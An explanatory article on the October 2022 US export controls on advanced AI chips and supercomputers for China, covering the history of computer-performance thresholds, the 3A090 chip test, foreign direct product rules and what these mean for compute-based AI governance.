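# The October 2022 US chip export controls and what they contributed to AI governance based on computing power

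## How export controls work and why computing power can be regulated

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. On 7 October 2022, it restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The rule also covered parts for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for making the chips. BIS (2022) justified the rule largely on military grounds, writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and monitor its citizens. The rule placed no safety duties on companies training AI models in the United States.

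Officials and researchers have also based rules and proposals for AI in general on chips and the calculations they perform. This approach is called compute governance, where "compute" means both the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and the chips that supply it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described four things governments were already doing with compute: paying for domestic capacity, subsidizing access for users outside the big technology companies, controlling exports, and requiring developers to report large amounts of compute.

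### From item to licence

Several US departments control exports. The State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury administers sanctions and BIS handles most "dual-use" goods, those with civilian and military applications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the 2018 statute authorizing the dual-use controls has no expiry date, unlike its predecessors, which Congress repeatedly let lapse. BIS exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

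An exporter starts by classifying the item. Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an export control classification number, or ECCN. In 3A090, the number BIS created in 2022 for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. The letter would be D for software and E for technical know-how. Most commercial products are not on the list and fall into a catch-all class, EAR99. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, advises that these products generally don't need a licence, but may need one for an embargoed country, a suspect buyer or a prohibited use.

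The exporter next checks the destination. Every listed item has at least one "reason for control", such as national security or regional stability, and a chart shows which countries each reason covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations give the example of a $10,000 shipment to Chad of an item controlled for both national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The chart has a mark for Chad in the relevant national security column but none in the anti-terrorism column, so the exporter needs a licence on national security grounds. The exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit, so it does not cover this shipment. Unless another exception applies, the exporter has to file a licence application.

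Within nine days BIS must approve or deny that application, ask for more information, return it or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may all review it. A department that gives no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. Disputes go through three interagency bodies and, if necessary, to the President.

The effect of a licence requirement depends largely on the policy for reviewing applications. BIS decides some applications case by case. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant shows a reason to approve, which makes the requirement close to a ban. The 2022 rule applied this presumption to most applications for advanced chips bound for China. Officials can also loosen or tighten the trade by changing the review policy, without changing the technical definition of the chip.

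### Users, uses and goods made abroad

Export controls based only on the item and the destination country don't cover ordinary goods sold to dangerous buyers. The Entity List fills part of that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programs for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing later widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

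In 2015, for example, BIS restricted exports to China's National University of Defense Technology because the university had used US-origin processors and boards to build the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which US officials believed were being used for work on nuclear explosives. The licence requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, so an exporter needs a licence to send the university even a basic US-made office computer that could go to an ordinary Chinese school without one.

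A listed company can get around the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also applied the restrictions to foreign firms in which listed entities own at least half, but in November it suspended this change for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

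An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. The 2022 rule created one for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (a cube about 35 feet on a side). A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. Exporters can normally send certain electronic components to China as replacement parts under a licence exception. If an exporter knows that a part is for such a supercomputer, the exporter cannot use the exception, and the presumption of denial generally applies. According to Berkeley Lab's guidance to its staff, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts.

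Factories outside the United States make many of the relevant chips, so the controls would achieve little if they covered only US-made goods. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to some items made abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can fall under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes an advanced AI chip on machines that embody the specified US technology, and a Taiwanese firm sells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The seller needs a licence from BIS even though the chip never enters the United States. As with other items subject to the EAR, the licence requirement depends on the chip's classification, destination, user and use.

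All these instruments were designed to control transfers of goods and know-how, but someone in China who rents time on chips in a third country receives no shipment. BIS added controls on certain kinds of remote access only on 16 November 2026, in a rule that the law firm Wiley summarized in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### Counting operations

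Two units are often confused. FLOP, for floating-point operations, counts the total additions and multiplications a computer performs, while FLOP/s is the number it performs per second. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, and the total computation used to train a model, called its training compute, is measured in FLOP.

The rate of calculation depends on the number format. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven, a 16-bit number about three and an 8-bit number roughly one. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions often need the long formats because rounding errors accumulate over many steps. Neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, can be trained with much less precise numbers, and chips often run about twice as fast each time the number length is halved. The supercomputer definition uses the same two-to-one ratio,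 with thresholds of 100 petaflops at 64 bits and 200 petaflops at 32 bits.

A chip's quoted speed means little without its number format. For this reason, BIS's later measure, total processing performance, multiplies the rate by the bit length. Sastry and colleagues prefer the term "operations" to "floating-point operations" because AI developers have been moving to lower-precision formats.

From a cluster's hardware one can estimate the compute of a training run:

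training compute = chips × peak rate × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the peak rate that goes into useful training work. Chips lose the rest waiting for data from memory or from each other, and large runs often land somewhere between 30 and 50 percent. Take 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second (about what Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, reaches in 16-bit arithmetic), running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

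10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

At 30 percent utilization the estimate falls to 2.3 × 10^25, and at 50 percent it rises to 3.9 × 10^25. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates but has to guess the utilization can still estimate the total to within a factor of two.

Another way to estimate the total is from the size of the model and the amount of training text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By this rule, training a model of 400 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes the same 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

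A single chip at the same utilization would need about 2,460 years for this run. It also has too little memory to hold the model. At 16 bits each, 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters alone would take ten chips. Training needs more memory still, because it stores several other values for each parameter.

Developers therefore spread the model and its data over thousands of chips, which have to exchange and combine their results at every step. Moving 800 gigabytes once takes 16 seconds over a link of 50 gigabytes per second and less than one second at 900. Engineers divide the traffic over many links and overlap it with calculation, but slow links still leave fast chips idle, which lowers utilization in the formula. For this reason, regulators have considered chip-to-chip bandwidth as well as processing speed when defining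 which AI chips to control, as BIS did in its October 2022 thresholds.

Demand for chips has grown faster than chips have improved. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, because researchers studying "scaling laws" had found that a model's basic error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. The laws are less reliable for predicting performance on specific tasks, which complicates using compute as a proxy for danger.

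### Four properties of compute

Importance alone would not make compute a good thing to regulate. Talent is important too, and no agency can license it by the unit. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is unusually governable because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and the product of a concentrated supply chain. They rate it against the other ingredients of AI, and against the trained model that comes out at the end:

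| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the paper concedes that its focus on deep learning, which uses far more compute than some other AI techniques, favours compute.

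Large clusters are hard to hide. A system of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business announced would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and would need a big building, a grid connection and permits. An owner could still put one underground or inside another industrial site. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder, because satellite images don't show it and a regulator needs the operator's records.

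Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. While one user occupies a chip, another cannot. Data and algorithms are harder to control because once somebody has downloaded a dataset or a paper, further copies cost almost nothing and nobody can take them back. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed. Model weights, the parameters of a trained model, are similarly hard to control after a leak or a public release, and running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Compute controls can therefore restrict the training of large models much more effectively than small-scale use afterwards.

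The formula relies on computing power being measurable. Inspectors can count chips, and manufacturers publish each chip's speed, memory and bandwidth. There is no comparable way to measure a researcher's talent. But even a precise count of operations is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more from the same compute, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Some specialized models may also be dangerous at a small fraction of the scale of frontier models.

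Export controls take effect through the chip supply chain, which a few companies dominate. As of early 2024, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-center AI chip design above 90 percent. TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds these machines.

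An old objection to export controls is that they fail, and American firms lose sales, when buyers can get a comparable product from foreign sources. Congress has told the government to consider this possibility since 1969, according to the Congressional Research Service. The objection had less force for chips because there were so few suppliers that buyers had little to switch to. But this concentration is the least permanent of the four properties, and export controls may themselves reduce it, since a buyer cut off from foreign chips has a strong reason to pay for domestic ones. Critics of the 2022 rule made this argument, and its defenders replied that China had been pursuing self-sufficiency long before the rule.

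The properties that make computing power possible to regulate hold whatever a government's aim, but the October 2022 rule was written against a rival state and is only a loose precedent for regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. BIS's chip thresholds measure hardware performance in operations per second, and its licensing requirements depend on where the chips go and who receives them. A frontier AI rule has to cover a US company training on chips it bought in the United States, and it has to address the total computation used to train a model and what the model can do. Calculating that total from a chip's operations per second requires knowing how many chips ran, how heavily they were used and for how long, and an export classification provides none of those numbers.

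## Supercomputer controls and early AI chip policy before October 2022

The US government licensed computer exports by speed long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. During the Cold War it worked mainly through CoCom, a committee of Western allies that began in 1949. CoCom kept a common list of goods to deny the Soviet bloc and could block a member's sale. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate supercomputer sales to other countries as well. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) calls this the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers for non-proliferation reasons.

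CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also keeps common lists, but each member makes its own licensing decisions and may sell what another member has refused to sell. From then on, the effectiveness of a US limit on computers depended on whether other suppliers were willing to copy it.

### A limit that kept moving

In 1991 the US and Japanese governments defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The governments said they were concerned about the development of nuclear weapons and missiles, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned*.

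The formula behind MTOPS, called composite theoretical performance, started from the number of operations a processor could in theory complete each second. It then multiplied that rate by a factor for the length of the numbers:

factor = 1/3 + (length in bits ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation therefore counted as one, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. The formula then combined the scores of all the machine's processors into a measure of raw capacity. In its 1998 study *Export Controls*, GAO, the audit agency of Congress (then the General Accounting Office), cautioned that this measure did not give a machine's actual performance on a particular task.

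In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan were in the first and needed no licences, while Iran, Iraq and other countries in the fourth could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third, where Washington saw a risk of proliferation or diversion. These were the main steps for that tier:

| Announced | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
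|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for all others |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for all others |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last figure is more than 970 times the threshold that defined a supercomputer in 1991. In *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) attributed that year's increase to continuing advances in technology.

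Officials chose 28,000 MTOPS by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A 6,100 MTOPS processor was due that autumn, and the industry expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. The administration put the limit just above that rating. Officials reportedly chose the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS in a similar way, since it matched the rating of a popular server design with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

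GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) criticized this reasoning for leaving out how a foreign military could use the computers. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 fell between the old civilian limit of 20,000 and the new one. The law required the President to address all of them in his report to Congress. He mentioned 22, and did not assess how US security would be affected if China or Russia could run any of them.

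The administration replied that hardware alone does not give a country a weapon. Simulating a nuclear explosion, for instance, also takes secret computer codes and data from real tests. That argument was weaker for China, which had tested weapons and could use fast computers to develop new ones with fewer tests or none.

Keeping the limit fixed would not have worked either. Engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced US fighter at the time, with a 958 MTOPS Cray supercomputer. By 2004, new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. A limit low enough to restrict the computers used for much of weapons design would have required licences for office computers around the world.

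Buyers also evaded the rules. After Washington refused to approve computers for Russian nuclear work, the weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese army weapons institute in Changsha. That computer was returned to the United States in November 1997. The same month, Congress required exporters to give notice of third-tier sales above 2,000 MTOPS and ordered officials to check where the machines went. China allowed no such checks until 1998. By January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections, though some were for computers so old that they no longer needed a licence.

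### Clusters and a new formula

The licence requirement applied to each machine separately, but a buyer could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster. By 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President announced the following year. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, estimated that linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost.

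Livermore estimated that clusters achieved at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines. Some problems cannot easily be split among many processors, and running a cluster without a vendor's software took a lot of labour. But Livermore noted that India and China had plenty of cheap skilled labour, and GAO concluded that the controls could not keep high-performance computing from countries of concern.

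GAO collected a dozen possible remedies, several of which have reappeared in debates about AI chips. One was to control the equipment that connects computers. Officials and companies objected that switches and interface cards were cheap and made all over the world. Another was to tag exported computers and monitor them remotely, but the owner could tamper with the monitor, and it could not show what the computer was being used for. In 1998 GAO had also recommended that the government study physically modifying computers to prevent upgrades, but the Commerce and Defense departments never examined that option.

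The government instead changed the metric. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which Wassenaar members had agreed on the previous December:

adjusted peak performance = sum over processors of (weight × rate of 64-bit operations)

The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, a unit based on trillions of operations per second. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, had a weight of 0.9. All others had a weight of 0.3, because officials judged that they delivered roughly a third as much on a representative range of work. A vector machine therefore needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary cluster above 2.5 trillion. BIS acknowledged that China already had commodity clusters among the world's 500 fastest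 computers, and aimed the limit at specialized systems that were harder to copy.

The 2006 formula ignored operations shorter than 64 bits. Cheap processors could by then do many short operations for sound and video, and counting these overstated scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. Ignoring them made sense for a rule about weapons simulation, but neural networks rely on short operations. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit ones. The old MTOPS formula would have partly counted the 16-bit rate, but the 2006 formula left it out entirely, so the rules in force in 2020 were a poor guide to which chips mattered for AI.

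The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still had to raise the limit again, which it did in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). Policy toward ordinary Chinese buyers had relaxed in the meantime. From 2007, a Validated End-User program let vetted Chinese companies receive some listed goods without a licence for each shipment.

### From machines to named buyers

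An Entity List restriction doesn't depend on a performance figure, so it doesn't lapse when ordinary computers get faster. In February 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added China's National University of Defense Technology to the list over the Tianhe supercomputers. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) also named the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, which housed the machines. BIS published no evidence of the suspected nuclear work, and it reviewed license applications for the four institutions case by case, which left it room to approve some.

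The listing did not stop China from building the world's fastest computer. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a machine in Wuxi with Chinese-designed processors, took first place in the world rankings. Withholding American processors was therefore no longer enough to keep China from the top. The machine's designers had been working on those processors since well before 2015, so its success is little evidence of whether the listing sped up Chinese chip design.

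The next listings concerned exascale computers, which perform at least 10^18 operations per second. In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) added the computer maker Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and three chip companies with ownership ties to Sugon. Sugon had publicly acknowledged having military customers, and a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute. The bureau listed the chip companies because of their ownership and the risk of future involvement. One of them, Higon, was the Chinese partner in joint ventures to which AMD had licensed processor designs.

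This time BIS applied a presumption of denial. It also updated the university's entry, because the university had kept buying under another name and at four addresses not on the list.

In April 2021 the Commerce Department added seven more organizations to the Entity List, including four national supercomputing centers and the chip designer Phytium. *The Washington Post* had just reported that a military research center was using a computer with Phytium chips to model hypersonic flight. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputing vital to "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons" and gave nuclear and hypersonic weapons as examples, but did not mention AI.

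### The Huawei rule and the 2018 Act

Phytium designed its chips and had TSMC make them in Taiwan. An ordinary listing covered chips made abroad only if they contained enough American content or were produced from certain controlled US technology. BIS had already faced this problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which it listed in May 2019. Huawei's chip design arm used American software, and TSMC made the chips partly with American machines, but most of them still fell outside US jurisdiction.

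In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei-designed chips that foreign plants made with US equipment. Huawei could still buy other companies' finished chips, so in August BIS extended the rule to any foreign-made chips produced with certain US technology or equipment if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September.

The rule showed that controlling a few kinds of chipmaking machine could cut off a company that bought nothing directly from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not apply the rule to Phytium or the other supercomputing organizations in 2021. In October 2022, BIS widened its existing rule for listed companies to cover 28 Chinese organizations, including the supercomputing groups listed in 2015, 2019 and 2021.

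An earlier export control statute expired in August 2001, and for the next 17 years presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring and renewing a national emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 ended that arrangement. It also exempted export control rules from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, take comments and delay the effective date. BIS had also skipped those steps in 2015, relying on an exception for military and foreign affairs.

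Section 1758 of the Act created a separate route for controlling "emerging and foundational technologies", for which Congress required public comment. In November 2018, about four years before the October 2022 controls, BIS asked for views on a list of candidates that included "AI chipsets". BIS avoided this route when it issued the 2022 controls, explaining that countering China was too urgent to allow a comment period beforehand.

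### AI chips become a policy subject

Nuclear weapons and missiles were the main concern behind the supercomputer controls. The case for treating AI chips as strategic goods developed separately, among AI researchers and policy analysts.

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*. They estimated the computation behind the best-known AI results since 2012 and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold. It had doubled every 3.4 months, faster than the six-month doubling that Sastry and colleagues later reported. They did not propose export controls, but their graph gave others a reason to look into who made the chips.

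Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019, took up that question. In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued that running advanced AI on older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more than running it on the latest specialized ones. A country without access to the latest chips would therefore struggle to work at the frontier of AI. Only a few companies could make these chips, nearly all of them in the United States or allied and partner countries, and China depended on imported equipment to make its own chips.

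The policy Khan drew from this differed from the one Washington adopted in 2022. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), he and Carrick Flynn wanted democracies to deny China the equipment for making advanced chips but keep selling it most chips. Continued sales would earn money for research, weaken the market for Chinese rivals, and preserve leverage, since democracies could withhold chips from particular harmful uses.

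That plan depended on sellers being able to tell harmful buyers from harmless ones. For *Silicon Twist* (June 2022), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET reviewed the Chinese military's public purchase records and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all American-designed, that it had bought through Chinese intermediaries. The sample was small and limited to what the military had chosen to publish, but it was direct evidence that chips were reaching the military despite lists of restricted buyers. In October 2022, BIS similarly wrote that China's "military-civil fusion" policy made restricted end uses harder to recognize.

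The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, gave the equipment strategy official backing in its final report in March 2021. The report urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and called for the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to deny China the most capable lithography machines. For AI chips themselves, it proposed lighter measures to prevent their use in human rights abuses and did not recommend banning sales to China.

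Several people moved from this work into the Biden administration. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and a member of the commission, took a senior technology and national security post at the White House in March 2021. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, ran the technology directorate at the National Security Council, and Khan joined its staff. These appointments make it very likely that the officials preparing the 2022 controls knew the research well.

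How much the research shaped the chip controls can only be inferred. In the background section of the October rule, BIS cited the earlier supercomputer listings and an intelligence assessment of China's nuclear forces, but no policy research. Agencies seldom credit think tanks in regulations, so this omission is weak evidence against the research's influence. A better reason for caution about that influence is that the rule stopped sales that Khan and Flynn, and the commission, had been willing to allow.

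### August and September 2022

The US government first acted on AI chips through letters to individual companies. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence, effective immediately, to send the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. The stated reason was the risk that the Chinese or Russian military would use the chips. Nvidia told investors that about $400 million in expected quarterly sales to China could be lost. AMD received a similar notice, which it said affected its MI250 chip but not the older MI100.

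The EAR allow BIS to inform an individual company of a licence requirement through such letters. The letters take effect quickly and need no publication, but they bind only the company that receives them. A competitor with an equivalent chip could have kept selling it until BIS issued a general rule six weeks later.

The Nvidia letter also covered future chips that roughly matched or exceeded the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. This revived the idea of controlling interconnection, which officials had thought impractical in 2000. Since then, fast links had become part of the AI chip itself, and Nvidia sold most of those chips. Testing connection speed also addressed clustering more directly than MTOPS had, because it singled out the chips best suited to working in large groups.

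On 16 September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the broader rationale at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Sullivan said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations" ahead in key technologies, but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips.

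This went beyond the commission's goal of two generations, and it removed the main reason for raising limits over time. In the 1990s officials raised the MTOPS limit as commercial computers improved, because they were trying to protect a lead in the most powerful machines. A government that wants the largest possible lead can leave its limit unchanged while American chips improve, as long as Chinese buyers cannot get comparable chips elsewhere.

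## The rule of 7 October 2022

BIS released the rule on a Friday and brought it into force in stages. The first controls on chipmaking equipment applied the same day. Limits on what Americans could do for Chinese chip factories followed on 12 October, and the controls on AI chips and supercomputers on 21 October. BIS issued it as an "interim final" rule, so it put the rule into effect first and then took public comments until 12 December.

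### The test for chips

Under the new classification 3A090, a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all its inputs and outputs in both directions.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

The bandwidth count excludes traffic to and from "volatile memories", the working memory beside the processor. Every fast chip needs quick access to its own memory, and the A100 reads from it at 1,555 gigabytes per second or more. Excluding this traffic means the count covers only the links between processors.

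Exporters could use published specifications to check the speed condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security told them to assume that all parts of the chip run at once and to take the highest rate the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. If the chip handled several number formats, they had to use the one that gave the highest product of speed and bit length. The bureau gave the example of 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, both of which come to 4,800. Analog processors, which have no natural bit length, were treated as if they worked at 8 bits.

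Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 8-bit rate of 624 trillion gives the same result. The A100's predecessor, the V100, reaches 125 trillion at 16 bits according to Wccftech, a hardware news site, giving it a score of 2,000. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2021), a US government supercomputing center, lists 300 gigabytes per second for the V100's links and 600 for the A100's.

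| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Score | Links between chips | Covered by 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 trillion | 2,000 | 300 GB/s | No |
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| H100 | about 1,000 trillion | about 16,000 | 900 GB/s | Yes |

Nvidia also advertises rates twice as high for "sparse" calculations. Many of the weights in a neural network contribute little to its output, so a developer can set half of them to zero in a fixed pattern. The A100 then skips the multiplications by zero, which Nvidia says doubles its throughput. This gives an advertised rate of 624 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a score of 9,984. But half of those operations are skipped, and a network without the pattern runs no faster. BIS told exporters to use the "dense" rate, which assumes no skipping. The A100 exceeded the threshold on either rate, but a chip half as fast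 would have exceeded it only on its sparse rate, scoring 4,992 instead of 2,496.

BIS did not explain why it chose 600 and 4,800. The A100's links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and its score is 4 percent above 4,800. The August letter to Nvidia had also used the A100 as its benchmark, so officials very likely set the limits to cover that chip. In 2000, by contrast, officials set the limit for supercomputers just above the performance of the machines manufacturers were about to sell.

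3A090 covers graphics processors, neural processors and many other types of chip by performance alone, whatever their intended use. But the formula favors the arithmetic that AI uses. At 64 bits, the A100's 19.5 trillion operations per second would score only 1,248, so the chip crosses the 4,800 threshold because of its speed at 16 bits and below. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, BIS kept that threshold in its 2023 revision, under the name total processing performance.

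The control covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing the links without slowing the processor. BIS had anticipated a simple form of this and applied the bandwidth limit to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed rate, so a restriction that the buyer could undo by reprogramming the chip would not have been enough. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China with permanently slower links.

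### The supercomputer control

BIS also wanted to restrict large machines built from chips that fell below the limits of 3A090. It set the threshold at 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet.

The number of A100s this takes depends on which of the chip's rates one counts. Nvidia gives 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the A100's standard processing units and 19.5 trillion for its tensor cores, units specialized in multiplying blocks of numbers. Since the definition refers to the maximum theoretical capacity, the higher figure seems the right one:

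100 petaflops ÷ 19.5 trillion per chip ≈ 5,130 chips

That is about 640 servers with eight chips each. At the lower rate, it would take about 10,300 chips. Reaching 200 petaflops at the ordinary 32-bit rate would take about the same number. Nvidia also advertises 156 trillion operations per second in TF32, a format that speeds up work on 32-bit data by rounding the numbers before multiplying them. The definition does not address such formats, but if TF32 counted as 32-bit arithmetic, fewer than 1,300 chips would be enough to reach 200 petaflops.

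A cluster of 5,130 A100s running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of the total for the 10,000-chip training run calculated earlier. But the definition does not include 16-bit speed, so a data center full of chips that did only 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic could train large models without counting as a supercomputer.

Without a limit on space, a capacity threshold could have covered computers that merely shared an owner or a network. A cloud company with 5,130 A100s spread over ten cities has a theoretical capacity of 100 petaflops, but the chips could not work efficiently on one simulation because data takes too long to travel between them. BIS's notes to the definition describe a typical supercomputer as thousands of "closely coupled" cores that need a lot of power and cooling. An exporter can often find out whether the parts of a foreign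 machine are in one hall, but would need detailed knowledge of its network to measure how closely they are coupled.

BIS did not explain the figure of 41,600 cubic feet, but the notes relate it to racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet and a floor area of 6,400 square feet, which is enough for 400 racks side by side. The space may include empty floor between racks and adjacent storeys of a building, so an owner could in principle get under the limit by spreading the equipment out. With two eight-chip servers in each rack, 400 racks would hold 6,400 A100s and reach 125 petaflops at 64 bits, compared with 62 petaflops with one server per rack. But longer cables would make the machine slower and more expensive, and if TF32 counted, even the sparser layout would exceed 200 petaflops at 32 bits.

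The restriction, in section 744.23 of the export regulations, required a licence for chips and computers in certain existing classifications if the exporter knew that they were for a supercomputer in China. One of these classifications was 3A991, to which BIS had just added chips capable of 8 trillion operations per second or of exchanging 150 gigabytes per second. The V100 exceeds both figures. A distributor could still sell V100s to an ordinary Chinese hospital without a licence, but needed one to sell them for a supercomputer.

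Section 744.23 also covered the operation, maintenance and repair of supercomputers, so it affected machines China already had as well as new ones. No licence exceptions applied, and BIS could notify a particular company that its sales to a particular buyer needed a licence. Without such a notice, whether a sale needed a licence under this section depended on what the exporter knew. A company selling to a reseller might not know where the chips would end up, and BIS advised such companies to ask for a written statement about the final user.

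### Foreign-made goods and the 28 organizations

To cover chips and computer parts made outside the United States, BIS created two new foreign direct product rules and widened the existing rule for companies on the Entity List. All three required the usual link to specified US technology, but they covered different goods and buyers.

| Rule | Foreign-made goods | What the seller knows |
|---|---|---|
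| Advanced computing | Chips that meet the limits of 3A090, and computers containing them | The goods are going to China, or into most kinds of equipment bound for China |
| Supercomputer | Goods made with the specified technology, at any speed | The goods are for a supercomputer in China, or for parts of one |
| Entity List | Goods made with the specified technology, at any speed | One of 28 listed organizations is a party to the sale, or the goods will go into something it makes, buys or orders |

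The advanced computing rule also covered chips that Chinese companies designed themselves. For example, if a Shanghai company uses American design software to develop a chip that exceeds the limits of 3A090, it needs a BIS licence to send the production design out of China to TSMC for manufacture, and TSMC needs one to send the finished chips back. BIS justified this by citing cases in which chips designed by Chinese companies had gone to the Chinese military.

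BIS published a model certificate to help companies work out which goods the rule covered. A supplier could use it to state that its product would fall under US jurisdiction if sent to China. The certificate was voluntary, and BIS warned that it did not replace a company's own checks.

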